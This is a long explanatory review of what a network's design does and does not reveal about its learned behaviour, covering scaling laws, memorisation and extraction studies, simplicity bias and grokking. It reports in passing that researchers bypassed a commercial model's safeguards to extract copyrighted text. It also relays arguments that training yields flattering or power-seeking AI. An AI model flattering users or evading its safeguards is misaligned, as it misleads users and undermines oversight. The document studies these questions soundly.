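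Researchers have also found simple numerical laws by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Another law concerns sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves upwards in its most curved direction. In a direction with curvature h, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom of the curve by 1 − ηh. Once h is greater than 2/η (100 for a learning rate of 0.02), each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train typical networks on the entire dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near it.

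Different networks also often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If networks converged like this in general, the data would matter more than the details of the architecture. But Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that how much convergence researchers find depends heavily on how they measure similarity. The remaining evidence, on hyperparameters (the numbers that developers set by hand), includes the theory's clearest practical success.

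### From narrow networks to wide ones

Trying many learning rates on a large model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it. This fails with standard settings because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

A simplified calculation shows why width matters. A unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose every input is 1 and one training step raises every weight by 0.001. With 100 inputs, the unit's output rises by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, it rises by 10, which could easily undo what the network has learned. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the change back to 0.1.

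Yang and colleagues developed a general theory of such adjustments. They write the learning rate as

η = η₀ · (width)ᶜ

where η₀ does not depend on the width. In the simplified calculation, c is −1. They then ask which exponents, for the learning rate and for other settings such as the size of the starting weights, keep training stable but still effective as the width grows without limit. Every acceptable combination leads either to a network whose internal features stay frozen or to one whose features change during training. Most tasks require a network to learn features, so the theory recommends the combination that lets them change, called the maximal update parameterisation.

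In 2022, Yang and colleagues compared this method with the standard one by training transformers of different widths on a collection of Wikipedia text. Under the standard method, the best learning rate fell as the width increased. Under theirs it stayed nearly constant, so researchers could predict it for wide models from experiments on narrow ones, which take less compute to train. For models that differ only in width, the K2 Team's empirical square-root rule for learning rates gives the same exponent of −1, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width.

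Here, knowledge of a network's design predicts the best learning rate before anyone has trained the network. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it describes infinitely wide networks, and the method is useful only because the best learning rate stops changing much at far smaller widths. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network also stabilize quickly as width grows, and that these largely determine the best learning rate. The prediction is about how to train the model, so a team that has the right learning rate still does not know which questions the model will get wrong.

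### The limits that proponents accept

Simon and colleagues aim for a theory of coarse, aggregate quantities, such as the average loss over a large body of text. They compare a theory that described everything to a map as detailed as the world, which would be useless.

Some of this optimism rests on a comparison with gases that Lillicrap and Kording had warned against. A few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. A brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The warning is weaker against a theory of average loss, which, like the pressure of a gas, sums up an enormous number of small events. It applies more strongly to predicting how a model will answer a particular question, since the answer may depend on a few specific things the model learned.

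Simon and colleagues also say that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They ask readers to write a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. Nobody knows how to do this, which is why people train networks for the task. Simon and colleagues look to mechanistic interpretability for questions of this kind, comparing it to biology and learning mechanics to physics.

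The theory is also a long way from covering large language models. Simon and colleagues expect that to take a long time, and hope in the meantime for useful results about the basic components. Researchers cannot reliably use any existing theory to calculate from the data and architecture how fast the loss will fall as models grow, so they have to fit the curve to models they have already trained. Zhao notes that a scaling law may summarise what happens without fully explaining why.

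### From data through structure to behaviour

Learning mechanics has so far explained more about the course of training than about what the finished model does. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) want to connect the two. They describe a chain in which patterns in the data shape the loss, the loss guides training, training builds structure inside the model, and that structure determines how the model handles new inputs. They think researchers need to understand the whole chain because two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in fundamentally different ways, as Networks A and B do.

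Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to industrial chemistry. Developers choose data, architecture and optimiser much as chemical engineers choose reactants, catalysts and conditions, and they use scaling laws to predict the loss as engineers use reaction kinetics to predict the product. Unlike developers, chemical engineers know what properties their product will have. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that most methods for making models behave well, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences, change the data that the model effectively learns from, and so affect its internal structure only indirectly.

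Singular learning theory, a mathematical framework developed by Sumio Watanabe, suggests one way this can go wrong. It mostly concerns Bayesian inference, which does not settle on a single set of weights but gives every possible set a probability based on the data. For n training examples, the theory gives each type of solution an approximate score:

score = n · loss + λ · ln n

The solution with the lower score is more probable. The number λ measures a solution's complexity. It is lower for a simple solution, which many neighbouring settings of the weights implement about equally well. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

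| Training examples | Simple solution (loss 0.102, λ = 10) | Complex solution (loss 0.100, λ = 50) | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,112 | 1,461 | Simple |
| 1,000,000 | 102,138 | 100,691 | Complex |

With 10,000 examples, the model learns the simple solution even though it is less accurate. If the developers wanted the complex solution, they can get the wrong model from data that contains no mistakes.

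It is uncertain how far this applies to real training, because gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable under Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the connection as a hypothesis, but they cite studies in which small language models learned simple patterns before more complex ones, starting with which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later how to match nested brackets.

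To apply the formula, a researcher also needs to know which solutions are competing. A person can think of the candidates for a quiz with two kinds of writer, or for a task with four training examples, but nobody can list them for a language model from its training setup. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the structure a model has learned as well as its training data.

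## The view that models are grown and have to be studied from inside

Some people who build language models say they do not know how the finished models work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to hear this, and rightly so. He and many others conclude that people have to look inside a trained model to find out what it has learned.

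### Growing and building

Amodei writes that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake in a task it usually gets right. By contrast, a food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. He quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who says that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses a plant's species, water, sunlight and trellis. The gardener's choices roughly determine where the plant grows, but not its exact shape.

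Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a similar contrast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". Their example of a crafted program is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do.

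*Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the book's website, also explains why some engineers are indignant when they hear that nobody understands AI. These engineers know a lot about adjusting the training code to get better models, so they think the claim is obviously false if they take it to be about the learning algorithm rather than the algorithm that the model learns.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states the position most compactly. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover a model's learned algorithms from its weights and internal activity. According to the review, developers design the training process rather than the capabilities of AI systems, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Its 29 authors do not necessarily all share every view in it. The review defines understanding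 a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Guest and colleagues do not accept prediction as a test of understanding, so the two camps can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether anyone understands it.

Developers say the same about newer models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that AI companies still did not know exactly how their newest technology thinks. Such admissions show what developers believe about their own knowledge, but the claim that knowing a model's design could not have told them more rests on a separate argument.

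### From a search to an unknown algorithm

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers choose a search procedure, such as gradient descent, and a score, such as the loss.
2. The search returns a set of weights.
3. Many other sets of weights would have scored about as well, and some of them would behave differently on new inputs.
4. No person picked the returned set over the others.
5. So someone who knows only the procedure and the score cannot tell which algorithm the weights carry out.

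The second half of step 3 is essential. The units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the network's answers. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 such orders. If all alternative solutions differed only in this way, it would not matter which one the search found. But networks A and B give different answers for (2, 0), so it matters which of them the search finds.

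Step 5 does not strictly follow from the others. Training might lead to the same algorithm every time, and then researchers could learn to predict it, as they can predict that simple linear networks pick up strong patterns before weak ones. The full recipe and the random seed do determine the weights, provided that the hardware behaves identically. But a short program that searches for the millionth prime number also determines its answer, and the programmer still has to run it to learn that it is 15,485,863. Gyges adds that nobody can work out from the training code what poem a model will write.

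We therefore need evidence to tell how often knowing a model's design falls short. Sharkey and colleagues give a case in which researchers knew almost everything they could want to know beforehand. The task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary. A small transformer trained on this kind of task learned to convert the numbers into waves and combine the waves, using the mathematics of the Fourier transform. Researchers understood its method only afterward.

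Modular addition has a formula, unlike next-token prediction, so researchers could check every answer the network gave. But they still did not know what procedure it used to get those answers. The network was tiny and its task was artificial, so we can infer little from this case about how much a language model's design leaves unexplained.

Sharkey and colleagues also describe image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Someone who had looked through the training photographs might have suspected this, but would still have had to test the trained model to find out whether it relied on the fingers, the fins or both.

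### Abilities nobody asked for and weights nobody can label

A reviewer of one of Trott's manuscripts objected that researchers already knew roughly how transformer language models work, and so did not need to study how the models use context to settle what a word means. The objection made Trott work out exactly what people do not understand. He replies that "we don't understand" usually refers to one or both of two gaps.

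Researchers cannot say with confidence which abilities a model will develop without being explicitly trained to have them, or why it develops them. Training adjusts the weights to predict tokens, but the finished model's predictions also depend on whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an event is plausible, and even what a character in a story knows. Trott adds that it is hard to tell whether tests of these abilities measure what they are meant to, so a good score on a grammar test does not prove that a model has grammar.

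"Not explicitly trained" describes only what developers asked for. The objective still rewards grammar, since a model that ignores it will predict written English badly. Anyone could have worked that out from the loss formula and a page of text, but not which of the thousands of things that would lower the loss a particular model would learn, or how it would learn them.

The other gap concerns the weights. Researchers can describe in general what attention does and list every multiplication in a particular attention unit, but without experiments they do not know which of the model's behaviours that unit contributes to. Even when they think they have identified its function, Trott notes, they generally cannot be certain. The architecture is also a poor guide to which parts to study. According to Sharkey and colleagues, single neurons and attention units often respond to several kinds of thing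 at once, so the parts that engineers named may not be the ones with recognisable functions.

Trott illustrates both gaps with an imaginary machine made of cogs and levers. Its builders train it to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and find to their surprise that it has also learned to drive. They do not know why learning to make fumes led to driving, or which cogs make the machine turn back.

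He has mixed feelings about the word "grown". It quickly conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but it leaves out what they don't understand and why. The comparison with plants also understates how much developers can observe, since they can read every weight in a model, while a gardener can't read the state of every cell in a plant.

Amodei overstates the case when he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A comment on the online essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* sorts human-made things by whether someone can readily answer the question "why does it do that?" It says someone can for planes, bridges and the Linux kernel, but not for trained models, cultivated plant varieties or most pharmaceutical drugs. Doctors rely on clinical trials when they prescribe a drug whose mechanism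 is unclear, but a trial mostly shows what happens in patients like those who took part. Testing a language model likewise mostly shows how it behaves on inputs like those tested.

### The moderate claim and the strong claim

The argument so far supports the moderate claim that nobody knows which algorithm a model has learned until someone studies it. Sharkey and colleagues, Trott, and Amodei all hold this, though Amodei thinks the ignorance is temporary. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. He was undecided about whether training tends to produce deceitful or power-seeking systems. He called the arguments for this vague and said he could sympathise both with people who find them thoroughly compelling and with those who find them laughable.

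Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. They argue that training gives AI systems drives that nobody intended, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would probably pursue something pointless by human standards and cause human extinction as a side effect. They compare training to evolution. Squirrels that hoarded nuts survived more winters, so squirrels now have an urge to hoard, even though they don't understand winter or reproduction. People like sugar because sweet foods used to be nutritious, and they still like it now that sweet foods often aren't. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer.

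They apply this to chatbots that flatter their users. They say the training data is equally consistent with two targets, doing what really helps people and doing what makes people say it helps. But if both targets fitted equally well, the data would not explain why models learned to flatter. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies, choosing the more helpful reply 90 times and a flattering but less helpful one 10 times. A model that always gives the more helpful reply matches 90 of these choices, and a model that always gives the reply raters prefer matches all 100. Training then favours the second model, and anyone who examined the ratings could have predicted this.

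Yudkowsky and Soares say that theory had predicted this outcome for decades, so flattery is a weak example of a goal that nobody could foresee. They could answer that people can foresee that a model will acquire some substitute for the intended goal, but not which one. This is more plausible, but the moderate claim does not establish it, because not knowing what a model has learned is no reason to conclude that it has learned something bad.

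The comparison with evolution is also disputed. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Breeders choose the traits they want, look at the offspring and adjust their choices. They often succeed, but may also get unwanted traits, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs. The researcher Quintin Pope rejects evolutionary comparisons altogether in a comment on Soares's *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023). He thinks the causes at work in evolution and machine learning are so different that an outcome in one is no reason to expect it in the other.

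### White boxes

Pope was defending an essay he had written with Nora Belrose, which argued that neural networks are "white boxes". Belrose (2023) had made the argument a few months earlier in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Parents and teachers cannot see most of what happens in a child's brain, so they have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments. Developers can read and change every number in a network, which makes gradient descent possible. Belrose argues that if a network contained a secret plan to kill people, gradient descent would almost surely weaken it, because the plan would not help the network score well and gradient descent favours the simplest solution that does.

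Soares answered that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Pope replied that this missed his point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He meant that adjusting the weights directly gives more control over a system than outside pressure does, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works.

Pope's argument does not contradict the moderate claim. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) proposed that both sides drop the words "black box" and "white box" and accept two facts. The first is that a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, while an aeroplane's designers could probably explain fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left in thin air. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can inspect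 all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain.

Networks A and B show how far developers can control a model without understanding it. If they want the answer 0 for (2, 0), they can add that example to the training data, and gradient descent will push Network B towards the right answer without anyone reading a weight. But somebody has to think of (2, 0) first, because the two networks give the same answers on the original four examples. Belrose's appeal to simplicity is meant to cover the cases nobody thought of, but it is a claim about inductive bias, and full access to the weights does not make it true.

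### Studying the training history

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, proposes an approach between this view and learning mechanics. In an interview for Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that most of her colleagues examine a finished model to find out how it works, while she wants to know why it works that way. For example, researchers might find a neuron that becomes active before the model writes French, and show that increasing its activity produces more French. They would still not know why the model developed that neuron, and Saphra thinks knowing why matters for predicting what the model will do.

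Some structures may be left over from an early stage of training. Image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, even though they look essential. Switching off a neuron in the finished model can also mislead people, since it may disturb other parts that depend on that neuron.

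Timing can provide better evidence. Saphra describes a language model, trained to fill in hidden words, that began to improve quickly at difficult grammar immediately after a certain internal structure appeared. She also compares training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions. If the runs that develop a structure also tend to generalise in a particular way, the two are probably connected.

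Like Simon and colleagues, Saphra looks for the explanation in training. But knowing a model's design doesn't include knowing the history of its training run, which nobody can know until the run has taken place. A different random seed can also produce a different history. Researchers therefore need copies of the model saved at intervals during training, ideally from several runs. Saphra says that companies rarely share such copies, and that researchers even more rarely get more than one run of a large model.

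## Does the design favour general patterns over memorisation?

Saphra's method needs the record of a training run, but many people think you can tell from the design alone that a language model learns general patterns instead of storing its training text.

### The loss and the lookup table

The loss formula has no term for generality, since it depends only on the model's probabilities. A lookup table that listed every opening stretch of every training document, along with the tokens that followed it, would do at least as well on the training text as any rule. In the example of the careful and careless quiz writers, the best rule had an average loss of 0.47, because no rule can predict when a careful writer will make a mistake. A table that lists each sheet's answers under the name at the top has a loss of zero on those sheets, but it has no entry for a new sheet.

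The order of training changes this somewhat, because the loss on each batch is computed before the model trains on it. If every passage occurs only once, storing earlier batches does not lower the loss on the next one, but learning a rule that holds across many texts does. A single pass through the data therefore favours general patterns, though only for text of the same kind. However, some passages in web text, such as licence notices and famous speeches, may occur thousands of times, and storing them lowers the loss on each repetition.

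To help a model handle new inputs, developers keep some text out of training and measure the loss on it, which exposes a model that has only stored its data. This test affects the model only if someone reads the result and changes how the model is trained. Developers also remove duplicates from the training data, which is hard to do completely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cut an already deduplicated web dataset into sequences of 64 tokens and found that 1 to 2% of the sequences were still duplicates.

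Another common measure is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

new weights = (1 − ηλ) · old weights − η · gradient

Here λ sets how strongly weight decay pulls weights towards zero. If ηλ is 0.0001, a weight with zero gradient halves in about 6,900 steps. Weight decay therefore favours solutions with smaller weights, but the formula doesn't guarantee that these solutions capture general patterns.

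Finally, developers train on far more text than the model could store.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured how much small transformers can store by training them on data with no patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and no rule can shorten it. After training, they calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the data with the model's help. This saving is the amount the model has stored. As they added more sequences, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

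The table applies this figure to one of Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models and to the largest K2 model, assuming that someone who knew every general pattern in the language would still need 3 bits to write down each token of real text.

| | Llama 3 8B | Largest K2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8 billion | 379 billion |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight | 29 billion bits | 1.4 trillion bits |
| Pretraining text | 15 trillion tokens | About 15 trillion tokens |
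| Capacity per training token | 0.002 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Share of the text it could store | 0.06% | 3% |

The capacity figure comes from networks with at most 20 million weights, so using it here is an extrapolation. Other experiments give lower figures. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for small transformers that memorised random labels. A higher figure would still not give a model room for all its text. Computers often hold each weight in 16 bits, and even if the Llama model could use all 16 for storage, it would have room for less than 0.3% of its text.

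So neither model can memorise everything it has read, but what it keeps need not be general. On the same assumptions, 29 billion bits would hold about 70,000 novels of 100,000 words each. A model could use half its capacity to store novels and the rest to store which words tend to follow which, and still be consistent with the storage argument.

Morris and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained small models on real text. When a dataset fitted within a model's capacity, the model mostly memorised it. Its loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached that capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room to store each example separately has to share information between examples. This is a good reason to expect some generality from a small model trained on a lot of data. But the shared information can be shallow, such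 as the fact that "the" often follows "of", which helps with millions of sentences.

### What models have stored

Researchers usually test for memorisation by extraction, which means giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. Morris and colleagues object that a match need not come from memory, since a model that can add may give the right sum for two numbers it has never seen together. When they trained models on large datasets without duplicates, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had not seen.

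Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) agree in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that researchers have to compare training passages with new ones, but they argue that extraction is good evidence of memorisation once researchers have done so. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given 50 tokens, the model produced the next 10 exactly for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%, so a long match is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a short one.

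They then made a similar comparison for whole books, using Llama 3.1 70B. For each book in the training data, they chose a later book by the same author and found the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token stretch of the later book's own prose. They counted a stretch of the earlier book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than this maximum. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

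The model was trained on all four books with the same architecture, objective and optimiser, so knowing the design in this narrow sense cannot explain why it stored most of one book and almost nothing of another. One likely reason is that people quote and copy some books much more than others, a fact about the data that a training recipe need not include.

A model can also store text that it would almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues expect 100,000 attempts per passage to produce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The least probable passages that they count as memorised would take, on average, longer than the age of the universe to appear.

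Commercial models can produce long passages too, despite their safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. When simply asked to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and then refused to continue, so its score reflects that refusal more than how much of the book it had memorised. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered 10% of the text or less.

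Higher figures for books in general should be read with caution. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* claims that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the method behind this figure is invalid. The study counts matches as short as five words, while researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A five-word phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from any fluent writer. The study also pools the matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and each prompt contains a detailed summary of the excerpt. Cooper still thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorised text.

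### Random labels

Earlier experiments on image classifiers showed that a network's design does not force it to generalise. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues reported that networks could learn random labels for their training pictures. Random labels follow no pattern, so the networks must have memorised them. Networks with the same design did well on new pictures when they were trained with the real labels.

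Mingard, Rees and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small scale in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits after corrupting half the labels, and the networks still matched every training label, including the corrupted ones.

These results show that the architecture does not make memorisation impossible, but it could still favour general patterns. Only complicated functions fit random labels, so even a learner with a strong bias towards simple functions would have to learn a complicated one to fit them.

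### A preference for simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed a reason why a network's design might favour general patterns. The parameter-function map matches each setting of the network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones, a search through the weights will tend to find a simple function, even if nobody designed the search to prefer one.

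Researchers can test whether a network's design favours general patterns by using functions of seven bits. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a function gives a 0 or a 1 for each. Each function can therefore be written as a string of 128 bits, which makes 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. "Always answer 0" is one, "copy the first bit" is another, and most of the rest look like a record of coin tosses. If a network learns the right answers for 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) still fit those answers. A learner that chose among them at random would do no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs.

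In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues gave an untrained ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity, K, with a method based on compression, so a function that always answers 0 has a low K and one whose answers look like coin tosses has a high K. Simple functions came up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely, and the probability of a particular function fell roughly in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ.

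This rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. There are about 1,000 functions at K = 10 and about 10³⁰ at K = 100. If the probability of each function falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2⁻⁰·⁸ᴷ (an invented figure), any particular simple function would still be more likely than any particular complicated one, but the network would be about 260,000 times more likely to compute some function with K = 100 than some function with K = 10.

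Valle-Pérez and colleagues could not easily change the strength of the networks' preference for simple functions, so some other property might have explained why the networks succeeded. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by using larger random starting weights in networks whose non-linear function is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. They trained networks with small and large starting weights until both got all 64 training answers right. When the target function was simple, the networks with large starting weights did much worse on the other 64 inputs. When the target was very complicated, both did badly.

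Even in the weakened networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function before training. This strong bias towards simple functions was not enough to make up for the huge number of complicated ones, and training did not correct the problem.

These experiments give the clearest support so far to the idea that a design can favour general patterns. Developers choose the size of the starting weights, and that size determined whether the networks could generalise from simple data. Mingard and colleagues could also predict how complicated the trained networks' functions would be. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity before training by the chance that a function at that level would fit the data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 randomly chosen examples. The predictions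 matched the results of 1,000 training runs well, but they did not show which function a particular run would learn, and the runs ended with many different functions.

The exact calculation is possible only because the task is tiny. Experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern, but Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the fit to the data for those tasks. In 2023 they wrote that the full question of why networks generalise so well "remains open". They also expected much of the success of models like GPT-4 to come from biases other than simplicity.

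*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for language models. The researchers trained more than 6,000 small transformers, with 40 to 120 million weights, and tailored the non-linear functions to particular kinds of text. A tailored design transferred only 128 numbers to a new model, yet on all seven datasets it improved either training efficiency or the results. Functions tailored to ordinary language also worked well for code, but those tailored to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on both language and code. When the researchers scrambled the order of the tokens before tailoring, the resulting functions worked very poorly, so the benefit did not come merely from how often each token occurs.

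A design can therefore make some general patterns easier to learn and others harder. Knowing this is more useful than knowing that transformers "prefer simplicity", but it is still uncertain whether the gains persist in large models.

### Does established theory explain it?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that well-established theory can already explain why networks with so much room to memorise still generalise. One of the standard results applies to a learner that chooses from N functions and makes no mistakes on m random examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

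(ln N + ln 20) / m

If the learner chooses among functions that take 100 bits to write down, N is about 2¹⁰⁰, and 1,000 examples guarantee an error rate of at most 7%. For functions of 1,000 bits, the guaranteed maximum rises to 70%, which is useless. Related results cover learners that can use functions of any length but have a "soft preference" for some of them. On this view, a network's ability to memorise random labels does no harm if the network prefers simpler functions when they fit.

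Simon and colleagues disagree, writing that networks generalise better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain. Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation must cover. The formula explains good results on new examples if training finds a short function that fits the training data. It does not explain why a given architecture and optimiser would find one, which someone would also need to know to predict a model's behaviour from its design.

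In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) raise a different objection, that classical theory cannot explain why a particular preference should suit the data. Their example uses arithmetic on a 19-hour clock. The output is observed to equal the input for 4, 8 and 11. The obvious rule is that the output always equals the input, so 0 gives 0. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the observations, and it gives 9 for the input 0.

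Standard advice is to choose a function from a small family. The obvious rule belongs to a family of 361 straight lines, but the other rule also belongs to a family of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Past success with simple rules cannot justify preferring the obvious rule either, because by the no-free-lunch theorem, any inference from past problems to the next one also needs a bias.

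Ebtekar and colleagues address this question using Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on what the learner already has. Someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the whole play in three words, but otherwise they need the full text. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to all the information a learner starts with. They prove that another method can predict better than Solomonoff induction only to the extent that that method already contains information about the data.

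No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would need unlimited computation. Ebtekar and colleagues cite what they call preliminary evidence that current AI systems roughly approximate it. If they are right, we would have a general reason to expect large models to find compact patterns. We still would not know which patterns a particular transformer misses, and the approximation could fail on inputs we care about.

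They also point out that, whatever a learner prefers, one can invent a language in which it has the shortest description. The claim that networks prefer simple functions is therefore testable only if researchers choose their measure of simplicity first, as Mingard and colleagues did.

### From memorising to generalising

Power and colleagues described grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising, in 2022. They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic operations with some entries missing. The networks took longer to generalise when they had fewer entries to learn from, and weight decay helped them generalise from less data. The same recipe and random seed could produce a network that has only memorised its entries or one that can complete the table, depending on when training stops.

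Morris and colleagues also use the word "grokking" for the change they saw when a dataset exceeded a model's capacity. But Power's networks got the training entries right before they generalised, so they evidently had enough capacity to store them. A lack of capacity cannot by itself explain why they later learned a rule.

Weight decay could explain how a network moves from memorisation to a general rule. Once the network has memorised the training entries, its loss is close to zero and the gradient is very small, but weight decay still shrinks the weights at every step. If a general rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights, training can drift towards it. A rule that needs smaller weights is plausible for a regular table of sums, but much less so for a list of unrelated facts.

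*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed Pythia-1B, a model with public training data and saved copies from many stages of training, and found that it memorised a lot of text early on, as the small networks did. But no general rule would let a model reproduce the exact wording of a novel without memorising it, and Llama 3.1 70B still had most of *The Da Vinci Code* memorised when its training ended.

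## When several general patterns fit the data, does the design settle which is learned?

Even when a network learns a rule instead of storing its examples, more than one rule may fit those examples. In a standard example from linguistics, the English sentence "The dog can run" becomes the question "Can the dog run?" One rule that produces this question, move-first, moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "can" or "has") to the front. Another, move-main, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

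| Sentence | Move-first | Move-main |
|---|---|---|
| The dog can run | Can the dog run? | Can the dog run? |
| The dog can see the cat that has eaten | Can the dog see the cat that has eaten? | Can the dog see the cat that has eaten? |
| The dog that has barked can run | Has the dog that barked can run? | Can the dog that has barked run? |

English follows move-main. Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear questions like the one in the last row, yet all of them learn move-main, and he concluded that people are born with a bias towards rules based on grammatical structure. Researchers can put a network in the same position by training it only on questions that fit both rules. Its answer to the last sentence then has to depend on something besides the training questions.

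### What trained networks did

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran this test on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were common before the transformer. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, then gave it sentences on which the rules differ and looked at the first word of the question it produced.

The GRU and the LSTM, two recurrent designs that engineers often treat as interchangeable, gave very different results. With the same form of attention, the median GRU put the main auxiliary first in 78% of the test sentences, and the median LSTM did so in 5%. Neither design has any obvious connection to grammar. Part of the difference seems to come from a limit that keeps a GRU's internal numbers between −1 and 1. When the researchers removed this limit from the GRU, its figure fell to 54%, and when they added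 one to the LSTM, its figure rose to 43%.

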